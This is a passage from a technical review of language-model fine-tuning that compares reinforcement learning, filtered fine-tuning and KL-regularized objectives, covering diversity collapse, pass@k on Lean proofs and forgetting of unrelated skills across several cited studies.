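Dymetman demonstrates the collapse with sequences of three tokens, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are valid. The base model chooses each token using all the earlier ones, and about 35 percent of its output is valid. The trained policy is a *bigram* model, which chooses each token using only the one just before it. It can't use the first token when it chooses the third, so it is *misspecified*, meaning that it cannot represent the filtered distribution. With only 27 sequences, Dymetman can compute every probability and gradient exactly.

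In Dymetman's example, the bigram model with the lowest forward KL from the filtered distribution produces valid sequences only 39 percent of the time. To see why, consider a simpler case in which the base model gives all 27 sequences equal probability. Among the valid sequences, the middle token is then unrelated to the last one, so the best bigram fit chooses all three tokens at random and produces a valid sequence a third of the time. In Dymetman's example, the lowest forward KL is 1.02. Invalid sequences account for 0.94 of this, which leaves only about 0.08 for changes in the proportions of valid sequences. The fitted model therefore preserves the variety of valid sequences almost perfectly.

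Reinforcement learning at small β does the opposite. It raises validity to nearly 1 but lowers entropy to about 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered distribution. The forward KL from the filtered distribution rises to about 6.3. The table shows the policy narrowing as β falls.

| β | Entropy | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | (0,0,0) 37%, with output spread over about 19 sequences |
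| 0.2 | 1.10 | (0,0,0) 63%, (1,1,1) 20%, (2,2,2) 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | (0,0,0) 97%, with most of the rest on (0,2,0) and (0,1,0) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | (0,0,0) 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | (0,0,0) 99.6% |

Misspecification explains part of this collapse. In a bigram model, the first and last tokens are independent given the middle token, so they can match every time only if the middle token determines both. A bigram model that always gives a correct answer can therefore produce at most three sequences, one for each middle token. At β = 0.2, the policy puts 97 percent of its probability on one such set, the three sequences that repeat a single token.

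The further collapse onto (0,0,0) must have another cause. A bigram model can mix the three repeating sequences in any proportions. If it used the base model's proportions, its outputs would always be valid and it would be closer to the base model than a policy that outputs only (0,0,0), so the reinforcement learning objective would be higher at every β. Gradient ascent evidently got stuck before finding this policy.

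Dymetman found a similar failure in a model that can represent the filtered distribution and uses both earlier tokens. When he trained it at small β, the strong early pressure toward validity still pushed it toward a single sequence. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse. A model can therefore lose variety during training even if it is able to match its target.

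The results were similar for eight random base models. At β = 0.02, the trained policies were valid 99.6 percent of the time on average, with an entropy of 0.23 and a forward KL of 5.9 from the filtered distribution. The best forward-KL fits had a divergence of 0.95 and were valid 43 percent of the time. Dymetman withheld the one token that the bigram model needed. A large language model can use all the preceding text, so forward-KL training should reduce its accuracy much less than this example suggests.

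### Alpha-DPG on Lean proofs

Experiments with language models often measure variety indirectly, by pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability Z, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Z)^k, so a model that always writes the same correct proof scores 100 percent. Average pass@k falls when training makes some problems nearly unsolvable. Suppose a model solves one problem 50 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 and 0.01 percent. Average pass@1 rises from 26 to 45 percent, but average pass@256 falls from 96 to 51 percent. A loss of variety can cause such a fall if the model stops producing a style of proof that only the harder problem needs.

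*Alpha-DPG*, the method that Kruszewski and colleagues introduce in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trains toward the filtered distribution with a divergence between forward and reverse KL. BOND adds the two KL divergences together, whereas alpha-DPG uses a single formula with a parameter α between 0 and 1:

D_α(π, π_filt) = [1 − Σ_y π(y|x)^α π_filt(y|x)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)].

It approaches forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1. For any α below 1 it is finite, even if the policy produces wrong answers. In training, the model samples its own answers, and each answer's log-probability gradient gets the weight

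[π_filt(y|x)/π_θ(y|x)]^(1−α) − 1.

At α = 0, these are the weights of KL-DPG. For every α, Kruszewski and colleagues apply the same cap of 10 and subtract the average weight of the other answers to the same problem.

The table shows the weights before this subtraction for the policy in the KL-DPG example. That policy's probabilities are (0.20, 0.04, 0.66, 0.05, 0.05), and it gives the second answer too rarely and the third too often.

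| α | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | −0.45 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.3 | −0.26 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.27 | −0.06 | −1 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 0.002 | −0.001 | −1 |

As α approaches 1, the weights on correct answers become equal, and the method becomes REINFORCE without a KL penalty. It then does almost nothing to restore a correct answer that has become too rare.

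Kruszewski and colleagues started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean. They took 10,000 solvable problems, held out 200 for testing, and trained each model for 200 iterations with 512 proofs per iteration. Each method in the table sampled four proofs per problem, except GRPO with a bonus for unlikely correct proofs, which sampled 32. The last column of the table gives the entropy of the tactics (proof commands) each model used.

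| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Tactic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 86.5 | 2.81 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 1.64 |
| GRPO, KL penalty of 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 2.67 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely correct proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 2.13 |
| Alpha-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 2.64 |
| Alpha-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 2.65 |
| Alpha-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 | 2.62 |
| Alpha-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 2.34 |
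| Alpha-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 1.57 |

Higher values of α generally gave higher pass@1, but the highest values lowered pass@256 and the variety of tactics. GRPO without a penalty lost its lead over the untrained model at about 16 attempts, and at 256 attempts it had solved 11 fewer test problems. GRPO and alpha-DPG at α = 0.999 made many problems of medium difficulty easy but made some others unsolvable within the same budget. With α = 0.25 or a strong KL penalty, only three problems became unsolvable. On one problem the researchers examined closely, GRPO wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

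The table supports forward KL less strongly than the gap between α = 0 and plain GRPO suggests. Plain GRPO had no KL penalty, so it had no tilted policy as its target and nothing to hold it near the base model. With a penalty of 0.1, GRPO came within about one point of alpha-DPG at α = 0 on both measures, which on pass@256 is a difference of two test problems. Adding the penalty therefore recovered most of the coverage that plain GRPO lost, without changing the direction of KL.

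Neither method came close to its target in this experiment. If the base model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, the tilted policy at β = 0.1 solves it more than 99.9 percent of the time, and every sample from the filtered distribution is correct, but the trained models averaged 61 to 62 percent. The differences between methods could therefore reflect their paths through training as much as their optima. Kruszewski and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest testing it by increasing α gradually during training.

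The Lean experiments did not include rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The experiment at α = 0 used KL-DPG, which samples from the current policy, so its results are only indirect evidence about filtered fine-tuning. Training only on correct answers does not guarantee variety when the sampler's own outputs are becoming less varied, as the rapid loss of entropy in RAFT++ showed.

### Expert iteration and reinforcement learning in ProofOptimizer

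Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) compared filtered fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in *ProofOptimizer*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten Lean proofs while keeping them valid. In each round of expert iteration, the model wrote four candidates for each of about 145,000 proofs. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the shortest valid candidate for each proof, if that candidate was at least 20 percent shorter than the original.

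One model went through three such rounds. Another went through two rounds and then a version of GRPO that used the fraction of the proof removed as the reward and had no KL penalty. The table gives the average percentage reduction in proof length for the best of 1 or 32 attempts, counting an invalid attempt as no reduction. The test proofs came from miniF2F and PutnamBench, a set of harder, university-level competition problems.

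| Training | miniF2F, 1 attempt | miniF2F, 32 attempts | PutnamBench, 1 attempt | PutnamBench, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of expert iteration | 45.1 | 70.6 | 6.9 | 24.7 |
| Three rounds of expert iteration | 49.0 | 72.3 | 8.2 | 26.3 |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6 | 70.9 | 14.9 | 21.1 |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning on the test proofs | 72.5 | 73.4 | 23.8 | 24.2 |

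Reinforcement learning did much better than expert iteration with one attempt but worse with 32. Gu and colleagues attribute this to a collapse in diversity. However, with 32 attempts, the reinforcement learning model did worse than the model it started from only on PutnamBench, where the proofs were about four times as long as those in training. On miniF2F it improved slightly, and its shortest proofs averaged 152 tokens, compared with 153 for three rounds of expert iteration.

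When Gu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning directly on the test proofs, the best of 32 attempts was barely better than a single attempt, so the model's outputs must have varied little in length. The model still had the best miniF2F result at 32 attempts. Low variety does little harm on problems a model has already practiced, but variety is useful on unfamiliar ones. Gu and colleagues used the expert-iteration model to shorten proofs repeatedly, with up to 1,024 samples per round, and reduced the average miniF2F proof from 334 tokens to 75.

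The comparison does not isolate the effect of KL direction, because the two methods also had different targets. Expert iteration roughly targeted the best of four candidates from the current model. Reinforcement learning had a graded reward and no penalty, so its objective was highest for a policy that always writes the shortest possible proof. Even a policy that fit this objective perfectly would produce little variety in its proofs.

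### Whether the target or the direction is to blame

Kruszewski and colleagues regard the filtered distribution as a sound target and blame the divergence for the loss of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues come close to the opposite view in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference policy, and that common settings give a target with only one large peak.

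Part of the disagreement is about what counts as variety. Kruszewski and colleagues want a model to keep the base model's proportions among correct answers, while GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. The filtered distribution always meets the first standard, but it fails the second whenever the base model strongly prefers one solution.

By the second standard, β mainly settles the choice between common answers and better ones. Two answers have the same probability in the tilted policy when

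r(x,y₂) − r(x,y₁) = β [log π_ref(y₁|x) − log π_ref(y₂|x)].

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one has a reward of 1. Their log-probabilities under the reference policy are −4.05 and −5.95, so the trained policy's preference should switch at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The trained policy favored the common answer at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10.

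Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the target instead of the divergence. It picks one good answer z as an anchor and replaces the reward of every answer y above a quality threshold with

r(x,z) + β [log π_ref(z|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].

The extra reward for a rare answer exactly offsets its low reference probability. In the five-answer example with β = 0.455, the original target is (0.18, 0.396, 0.324, 0.05, 0.05). With the second answer as the anchor, MARA changes this target to about (0.31, 0.31, 0.31, 0.04, 0.04). GX-Chen and colleagues report that the method increased diversity without reducing quality, both in language models and in models that design molecules. It worked with either a forward or a reverse KL penalty, but neither penalty was enough on its own.

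Reversing the KL penalty does not have this effect. If the objective charges β KL(π_ref || π) instead of β KL(π || π_ref), its optimum is

π(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x) / [Λ − r(x,y)],

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards keep their reference odds, as they do in the tilted policy. In the five-answer example with β = 0.455, the reversed penalty lowers the target's accuracy from 90 to 82 percent and leaves the proportions of the correct answers unchanged.

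The main question is whether a language model is flexible enough to match its target. GX-Chen and colleagues treat foundation models as flexible, in which case the direction of KL should matter little at the optimum, while Dymetman treats them as misspecified, in which case it can matter a great deal. His experiment with the flexible three-token model complicates both positions, because variety collapsed even though the model could have matched the target.

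A narrow target also does not explain what happened to plain GRPO in the Lean experiment. All correct proofs had the same reward, and without a KL penalty, every policy that is always correct scored equally under the objective. The path of training must have determined which of these policies the model moved toward.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation of this kind. The paper attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward, and describes a KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. This agrees with the drift in the idealized policy trained on fresh samples, where the most common correct answer gains the most from each update. The paper's remedy is to divide each sampled outcome's reward by its current probability. If this ratio counts as a constant in the gradient, the expected update is

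Σ_y r(x,y) ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x),

which is proportional to the supervised gradient on answers drawn in proportion to their rewards. The remedy is therefore a form of forward-KL training with a new target. With a verifier, that target gives every correct answer the same probability, so the five-answer example would have the target (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0). This would make little sense for long texts, which have countless correct wordings, but the method can add a KL penalty to stay near the reference policy.

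### Ablations that compare the two directions

Several recent papers compare the two directions of KL, but they measure different divergences. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) switched the direction of a token-by-token KL penalty between the current policy and a frozen reference model. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, reverse KL gave higher pass@16 than forward KL on five of six mathematics benchmarks, including MATH500 (84.8 against 75.6 percent), but lower pass@16 on AIME 2025 (11.8 against 18.9 percent). Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

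A small change in the implementation reversed both results. When Yao and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the average penalty from each token's penalty, reverse KL scored lower than forward KL on MATH500 (68.3 against 75.2 percent) and higher on AIME 2025 (19.9 against 10.5 percent). Which direction scores higher in this experiment therefore depends on how the developer estimates and applies the penalty.

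*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) varies a penalty that keeps the policy close to the one that produced the latest samples. Forward KL made learning more stable but gave lower final performance, which the paper attributes to restricted exploration. The comparison measured performance on human preferences, so it does not show which direction preserves more correct answers.

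*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) links standard objectives, including those with a reverse-KL penalty, to lower pass@k, and favors alternatives to reverse KL. According to Dymetman, forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, improved both pass@1 and pass@k in the paper's experiments.

All three papers vary a penalty that regularizes reinforcement learning. Adding a forward-KL penalty does not turn reinforcement learning into forward-KL training, so their results are more useful for choosing a regularizer than for choosing between reinforcement learning and filtered fine-tuning.

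## Forgetting under filtered fine-tuning and on-policy RL

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks outside the training set, which is called *forgetting*. The term does not cover the loss of some correct answers to the training prompts. The divergences compared so far cover only the training prompts, so they do not measure forgetting directly. A policy with separate parameters for every prompt could collapse onto a single proof of a theorem and still write poems exactly as before. Real models use the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one task also changes the answers to others.

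A model that loses variety in its outputs need not also lose unrelated skills. GRPO without a KL penalty sharply reduced the variety of Lean proofs, but in other experiments the same kind of training left unrelated skills almost intact.

### Distance from the base model

Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on four tasks. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, on picking up a can in a simulator. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks for the language model and on opening and closing drawers for the robot. The reinforcement learning used a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. The answers for supervised fine-tuning came from models other than the base model, such as GPT-4o for chemistry.

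The researchers trained dozens of language models with different hyperparameters and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no change on the old ones. Models trained with supervision lost old skills as they gained new ones, most sharply in mathematics. On the chemistry task, supervised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed the same trade-off.

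To find out what determines forgetting, they built a task small enough to train on hundreds of times. They first trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits by parity, where any label of the right parity counts as correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much of the clothing task it forgot. The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π_ref || π), measured on the digits. A quadratic function of this divergence fit forgetting with R² = 0.96 across both reinforcement learning and supervised training, and with R² = 0.71 in the language models.

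Shenfeld and colleagues call this quantity forward KL because the base model comes first. Supervised training minimizes a different forward KL, in which the training target comes first. The order matters little here, since the reverse, KL(π || π_ref), reached 0.93. Measures of weight change reached only 0.34 to 0.58.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used the toy task to test directly whether supervised training itself causes the forgetting. They drew "oracle" labels from the always-correct distribution closest to the base model. Networks trained on these labels with supervision forgot less than networks trained with reinforcement learning. The ordinary supervised runs had used arbitrary labels, for example 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. The base model had learned from labels chosen at random among the five correct ones. The oracle labels roughly kept that spread, while the arbitrary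 labels trained the network out of it.

The oracle is in fact the filtered distribution, although *RL's Razor* does not use that name. A formula in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) makes this clear. Let Z be the base model's accuracy on a prompt and μ the trained policy's, and let the superscripts + and − mark a policy conditioned on correct and on wrong answers. Then

KL(π_ref || π) = Z log(Z/μ) + (1 − Z) log[(1 − Z)/(1 − μ)] + Z KL(π_ref⁺ || π⁺) + (1 − Z) KL(π_ref⁻ || π⁻).

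At a given accuracy μ, the first two terms are fixed. The last two are zero if the policy keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers and among wrong ones, as the reward-tilted policy does under a verifier. The tilted policy is therefore the closest policy to the base model at each accuracy, and it approaches the filtered distribution as μ approaches 1.

Higher accuracy always requires some distance by this measure. In the five-answer example, the smallest possible divergence is 0.51 at 90 percent accuracy and 1.61 at 99 percent, and it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. A fair comparison of forgetting therefore has to compare methods at the same accuracy on the new task. *Denser ≠ Better* assumes that this divergence is linked to forgetting but does not test the link.

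### Fresh correct answers behave like GRPO

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised training on answers from an outside source in two main ways. It samples answers from the current model, and it usually lowers the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the chemistry task.

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
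| Current model's samples | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models' answers | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, so it is filtered fine-tuning with new samples at every step. It behaved much like GRPO, with little forgetting and a small divergence from the base model. SimPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Learning from wrong answers therefore does not explain why GRPO forgets less. The convergence theorem in *RL's Razor* suggests why new samples might help, but it relies on assumptions that neural networks do not satisfy.

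The four-way comparison does not include a single round of filtered fine-tuning on the base model's own answers. Both of its offline methods used other models' answers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of stale samples from the effect of using another model's samples.

### Training on the initial model's own answers

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) included the missing case. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on one of three tasks: instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, on competition mathematics and on two safety benchmarks.

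*Self-SFT* drew five answers per prompt from the initial model and trained on all the correct ones for two epochs. A second supervised method used correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model. GRPO also drew five answers per prompt, but from the current model. The table gives the average drop on the other tasks in percentage points, with KL(π_ref || π) on the trained task in parentheses. A negative drop is an improvement.

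| Model and trained task | Self-SFT | Outside answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1,254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

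Self-SFT caused more forgetting than GRPO in every row, and Chen and colleagues report that this also held when the two had similar gains on the trained task. Larger models also forgot more after supervised training on outside answers than after GRPO. On Countdown, supervised training on outside answers raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 25.5 points but lowered its performance on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised its Countdown score by 60.4 points with no loss on other tasks.

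Some of the forgetting may reflect changed habits rather than lost ability. After supervised training on Countdown, the same Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, fell from 41.6 percent to zero, which could happen if it answered every request like an arithmetic puzzle. Shenfeld and colleagues found evidence of a deeper change in their own models when they compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. Similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training.

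Chen and colleagues also tried REINFORCE, whose reward signal comes only from fresh correct answers when the reward is 0/1. It forgot about as little as GRPO in most cases, which agrees with the 1–0 Reinforce result. It also often learned less (7.5 points on Countdown with the larger Llama model), and a model that has changed little has had less opportunity to forget. GRPO had a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting with and without its KL penalty, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

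*Iterative-SFT* regenerates the data much less often, sampling from the current model only at the start of each epoch and training on the correct answers. This is expert iteration with one epoch per round. With both Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, it matched or exceeded the target accuracy of training on outside answers, with little or no more forgetting than GRPO. In another experiment, supervised training on answers saved from a GRPO run gained slightly less than GRPO and forgot slightly more.

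These results only partly support the link between forgetting and distance from the base model. GRPO had the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in every row of the table. But in four of the six rows, the supervised method with the smaller divergence of the two forgot more. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52.

Two other studies found a similarly uneven relation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, each based on only six runs. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), which uses a different measure of distance, compares a supervised run with a run of on-policy distillation, which trains a model on its own samples to match a teacher. The two models drifted almost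 equally far from the base model, but the distilled model retained 95 percent of its earlier performance and the supervised one 83 percent. Distance on the new task is a useful warning sign but does not determine how much a model forgets.

### What the Gaussian models explain

Reverse KL tends to drop modes, so one might expect reinforcement learning to forget more than supervised training. Chen and colleagues tested this with a policy that produces a single number. A bell curve near −3 represents old skills, and another at 3.5 represents the new task. They trained until the policy's overlap with the new curve had risen by 0.9, then measured how much of its overlap with the old curve it had lost.

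If the policy is a single bell curve, it has to move away from the old skills to reach the new task. Forward KL lost 0.64 of the overlap and reverse KL lost 0.70, because forward KL stretches the curve over more of the old region. The order reverses if the policy starts with two curves, one over the old skills and a spare one at 0.5. Reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new task and left the other largely intact, while forward KL lost 0.12. When the spare curve started four or more units from the new task instead of three, reverse KL also caused forgetting.

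The forward-KL runs trained only on samples from the new curve. This resembles training on answers from an outside source, whereas filtered answers from the base model would mostly lie near the policy's starting curves. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about Self-SFT.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan turned the two-curve model into theorems. Their policy puts a share β of its probability on the old curve and the rest on the new one. If the two curves do not overlap and the data contain only new samples, the forward KL is

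log[1/(1 − β)] + a constant,

which is lowest at β = 0. The policy gives up its old behavior completely, even though it can represent it perfectly. The same optimum holds for overlapping curves of any shape. If old samples make up a share λ of the data, the optimum becomes β = λ. Adding old samples to the training data, known as *replay*, thus prevents this collapse.

Reverse KL instead preserves the old curve when the target includes it. If the target gives the old curve a share α, the optimum is β = α. If the old curve is already in the right place, the pull on it is at most of order exp(−δ²/8), ignoring slower-growing factors, where δ is the separation between the curves in standard deviations. This exponential is 0.14 at δ = 4 and 0.0003 at δ = 8.

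In practice, small batches can undo this protection. If β is 0.01, a batch of 64 samples from the policy has a 53 percent chance of containing no old behavior, in which case the update is computed as if only the new task existed. Mixing in 5 percent replay lowers that chance to 2 percent. The importance weights needed to correct for the added samples never exceed 1.06.

In the theorems, the target for reverse KL includes the old behavior, but the target for forward KL does not. If forward KL used the same mixed target, its optimum would also be at β = α. In this model, the optimum retains old behavior because the target includes it, and the direction of KL mainly affects how training reaches the optimum. For methods that tilt a frozen reference policy by reward, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that training can preserve only behavior that the reference already has.

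Their replay result also suggests when filtering protects old behavior, although they do not analyze filtering. Suppose the base model answers a prompt in an old style 90 percent of the time and in a new style 10 percent of the time, and the verifier passes 10 percent of the old-style answers and 90 percent of the new-style ones. Half of the kept answers are then in the old style, and forward-KL training preserves that share. Behavior on unrelated prompts is not protected in this way because those prompts never appear in the data.

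### Why one round of filtering forgot more than RL

Of all distributions that are always correct, the filtered distribution is the nearest to the base model, and in the toy task training toward it caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Self-SFT nominally has the same target but caused far more forgetting. These results conflict only if Self-SFT reached that target.

The measured divergences suggest that Self-SFT usually changed the relative probabilities of answers that the filter treats alike. If the base model is right half the time, reducing its errors to one in a million requires a KL(π_ref || π) of only 6.2. The Self-SFT models had divergences of 25 to 896 on five of the six rows, which improved accuracy cannot plausibly explain. This is an inference from averages over 100 examples, but the gap is very large. Qwen on MMLU is the exception. Its divergence on the trained prompts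 was only 3.0, yet it still lost 14 points on other tasks.

The most direct evidence is for learning rate as a cause of forgetting. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained small models to match the token probabilities of larger ones. They separately varied which model wrote the answers, the direction of KL, and the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, average performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model wrote the answers. Forward KL reached 71 to 73 percent accuracy on the new tasks at either rate, so the higher rate increased forgetting without improving performance on those tasks.

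Chen and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.0001 for the two small models in the table, twice the higher rate that Piskorz and colleagues used in that comparison. Chen and colleagues also tested Self-SFT at 0.00001, where it forgot less but did not reach the same target accuracy even after ten epochs. They list one rate per model rather than one per method, so GRPO may also have run at 0.0001. If it did, the rate alone cannot explain why only Self-SFT forgot. Their larger models also forgot heavily when trained on outside answers at 0.000005, although suitable rates differ between model sizes.

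Other work supports a role for the learning rate without settling how large it is.

- *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained models with 6 million parameters on English and then on Spanish. At the same final loss on Spanish, lower fine-tuning rates led to less forgetting of English, with diminishing returns.
- *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that high rates do more damage to checkpoints from the end of pretraining, when the pretraining rate has decayed.
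- *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) revisits settings from Chen and colleagues and from a 2026 paper led by Shenfeld. In the latter's settings, changing only the learning rate and batch size gave a supervised run that forgot less at similar gains. The researchers also had difficulty reproducing the reported extent of forgetting.

Unfamiliar training data explains forgetting from outside answers better than forgetting from Self-SFT. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to tokens that contradict a confident prediction by the model, and masking those tokens nearly eliminated it. A model's own samples contain few such tokens. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) bounds the forgetting in each step by a quantity that grows with the learning rate and the square root of the training loss. The loss normally starts lower on a model's own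 answers, which would favor Self-SFT over outside answers, but Self-SFT forgot less in only three of the table's six rows.

The fixed pool is another plausible cause of the large divergences, though no experiment has isolated its effect. Five samples cover few of the ways to answer a prompt, and a second epoch repeats them. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves in a simplified model that supervised training reinforces only the strategies in its demonstrations, while reinforcement learning amplifies every valid strategy of the base model. Training on a small pool may therefore move the policy away from valid strategies that the pool lacks.

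Iterative-SFT does not isolate the cause of forgetting either, because each epoch it trains on answers that are both new and sampled from an updated model. Drawing new answers from the *initial* model each epoch would separate these two changes. If that alone prevented forgetting, the cause would be repetition of a small pool of answers; otherwise, it would be the outdated sampler.

Single-round filtering may also need more training to achieve the same gain as GRPO. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on counting problems. On the 73 prompts that the base model sometimes solved, a single round of filtering took 1,664 optimizer steps and left test accuracy at 66.9 percent, about the base model's level. Three rounds reached 70.1 percent, and GRPO reached 77.8 percent in 300 steps. By the end of GRPO training on a broader set of prompts, 61 to 70 percent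 of groups had identical rewards within the group and contributed no gradient. Chaudhry did not study forgetting, but a method that improves accuracy less per step needs more or larger steps to match GRPO's gain, and each step can disturb other skills.

One round of filtered fine-tuning does not always cause much more forgetting than on-policy RL. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) fine-tuned a model on its own successful answers, written with extra feedback in the prompt. The model scored 42.7 percent on the programming task it was trained for, compared with 41.2 for GRPO. Its average on held-out benchmarks was 41.4, compared with 41.8 for GRPO. The feedback changes the sampling distribution, as STaR's hints do, so this experiment is similar to Self-SFT but does not replicate it.

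The toy experiment also made the filtered target much easier to reach. Each answer was one of ten labels, so the training images showed the whole distribution many times. The researchers could calculate the target exactly, and they selected the best trade-offs from about 500 runs and checkpoints per method. In a language model, five sampled answers represent a distribution over an enormous number of texts, and Chen and colleagues tried only a few settings for Self-SFT. The oracle result is good evidence that the filtered distribution is a safe target, but not that one round of ordinary fine-tuning will reach it.
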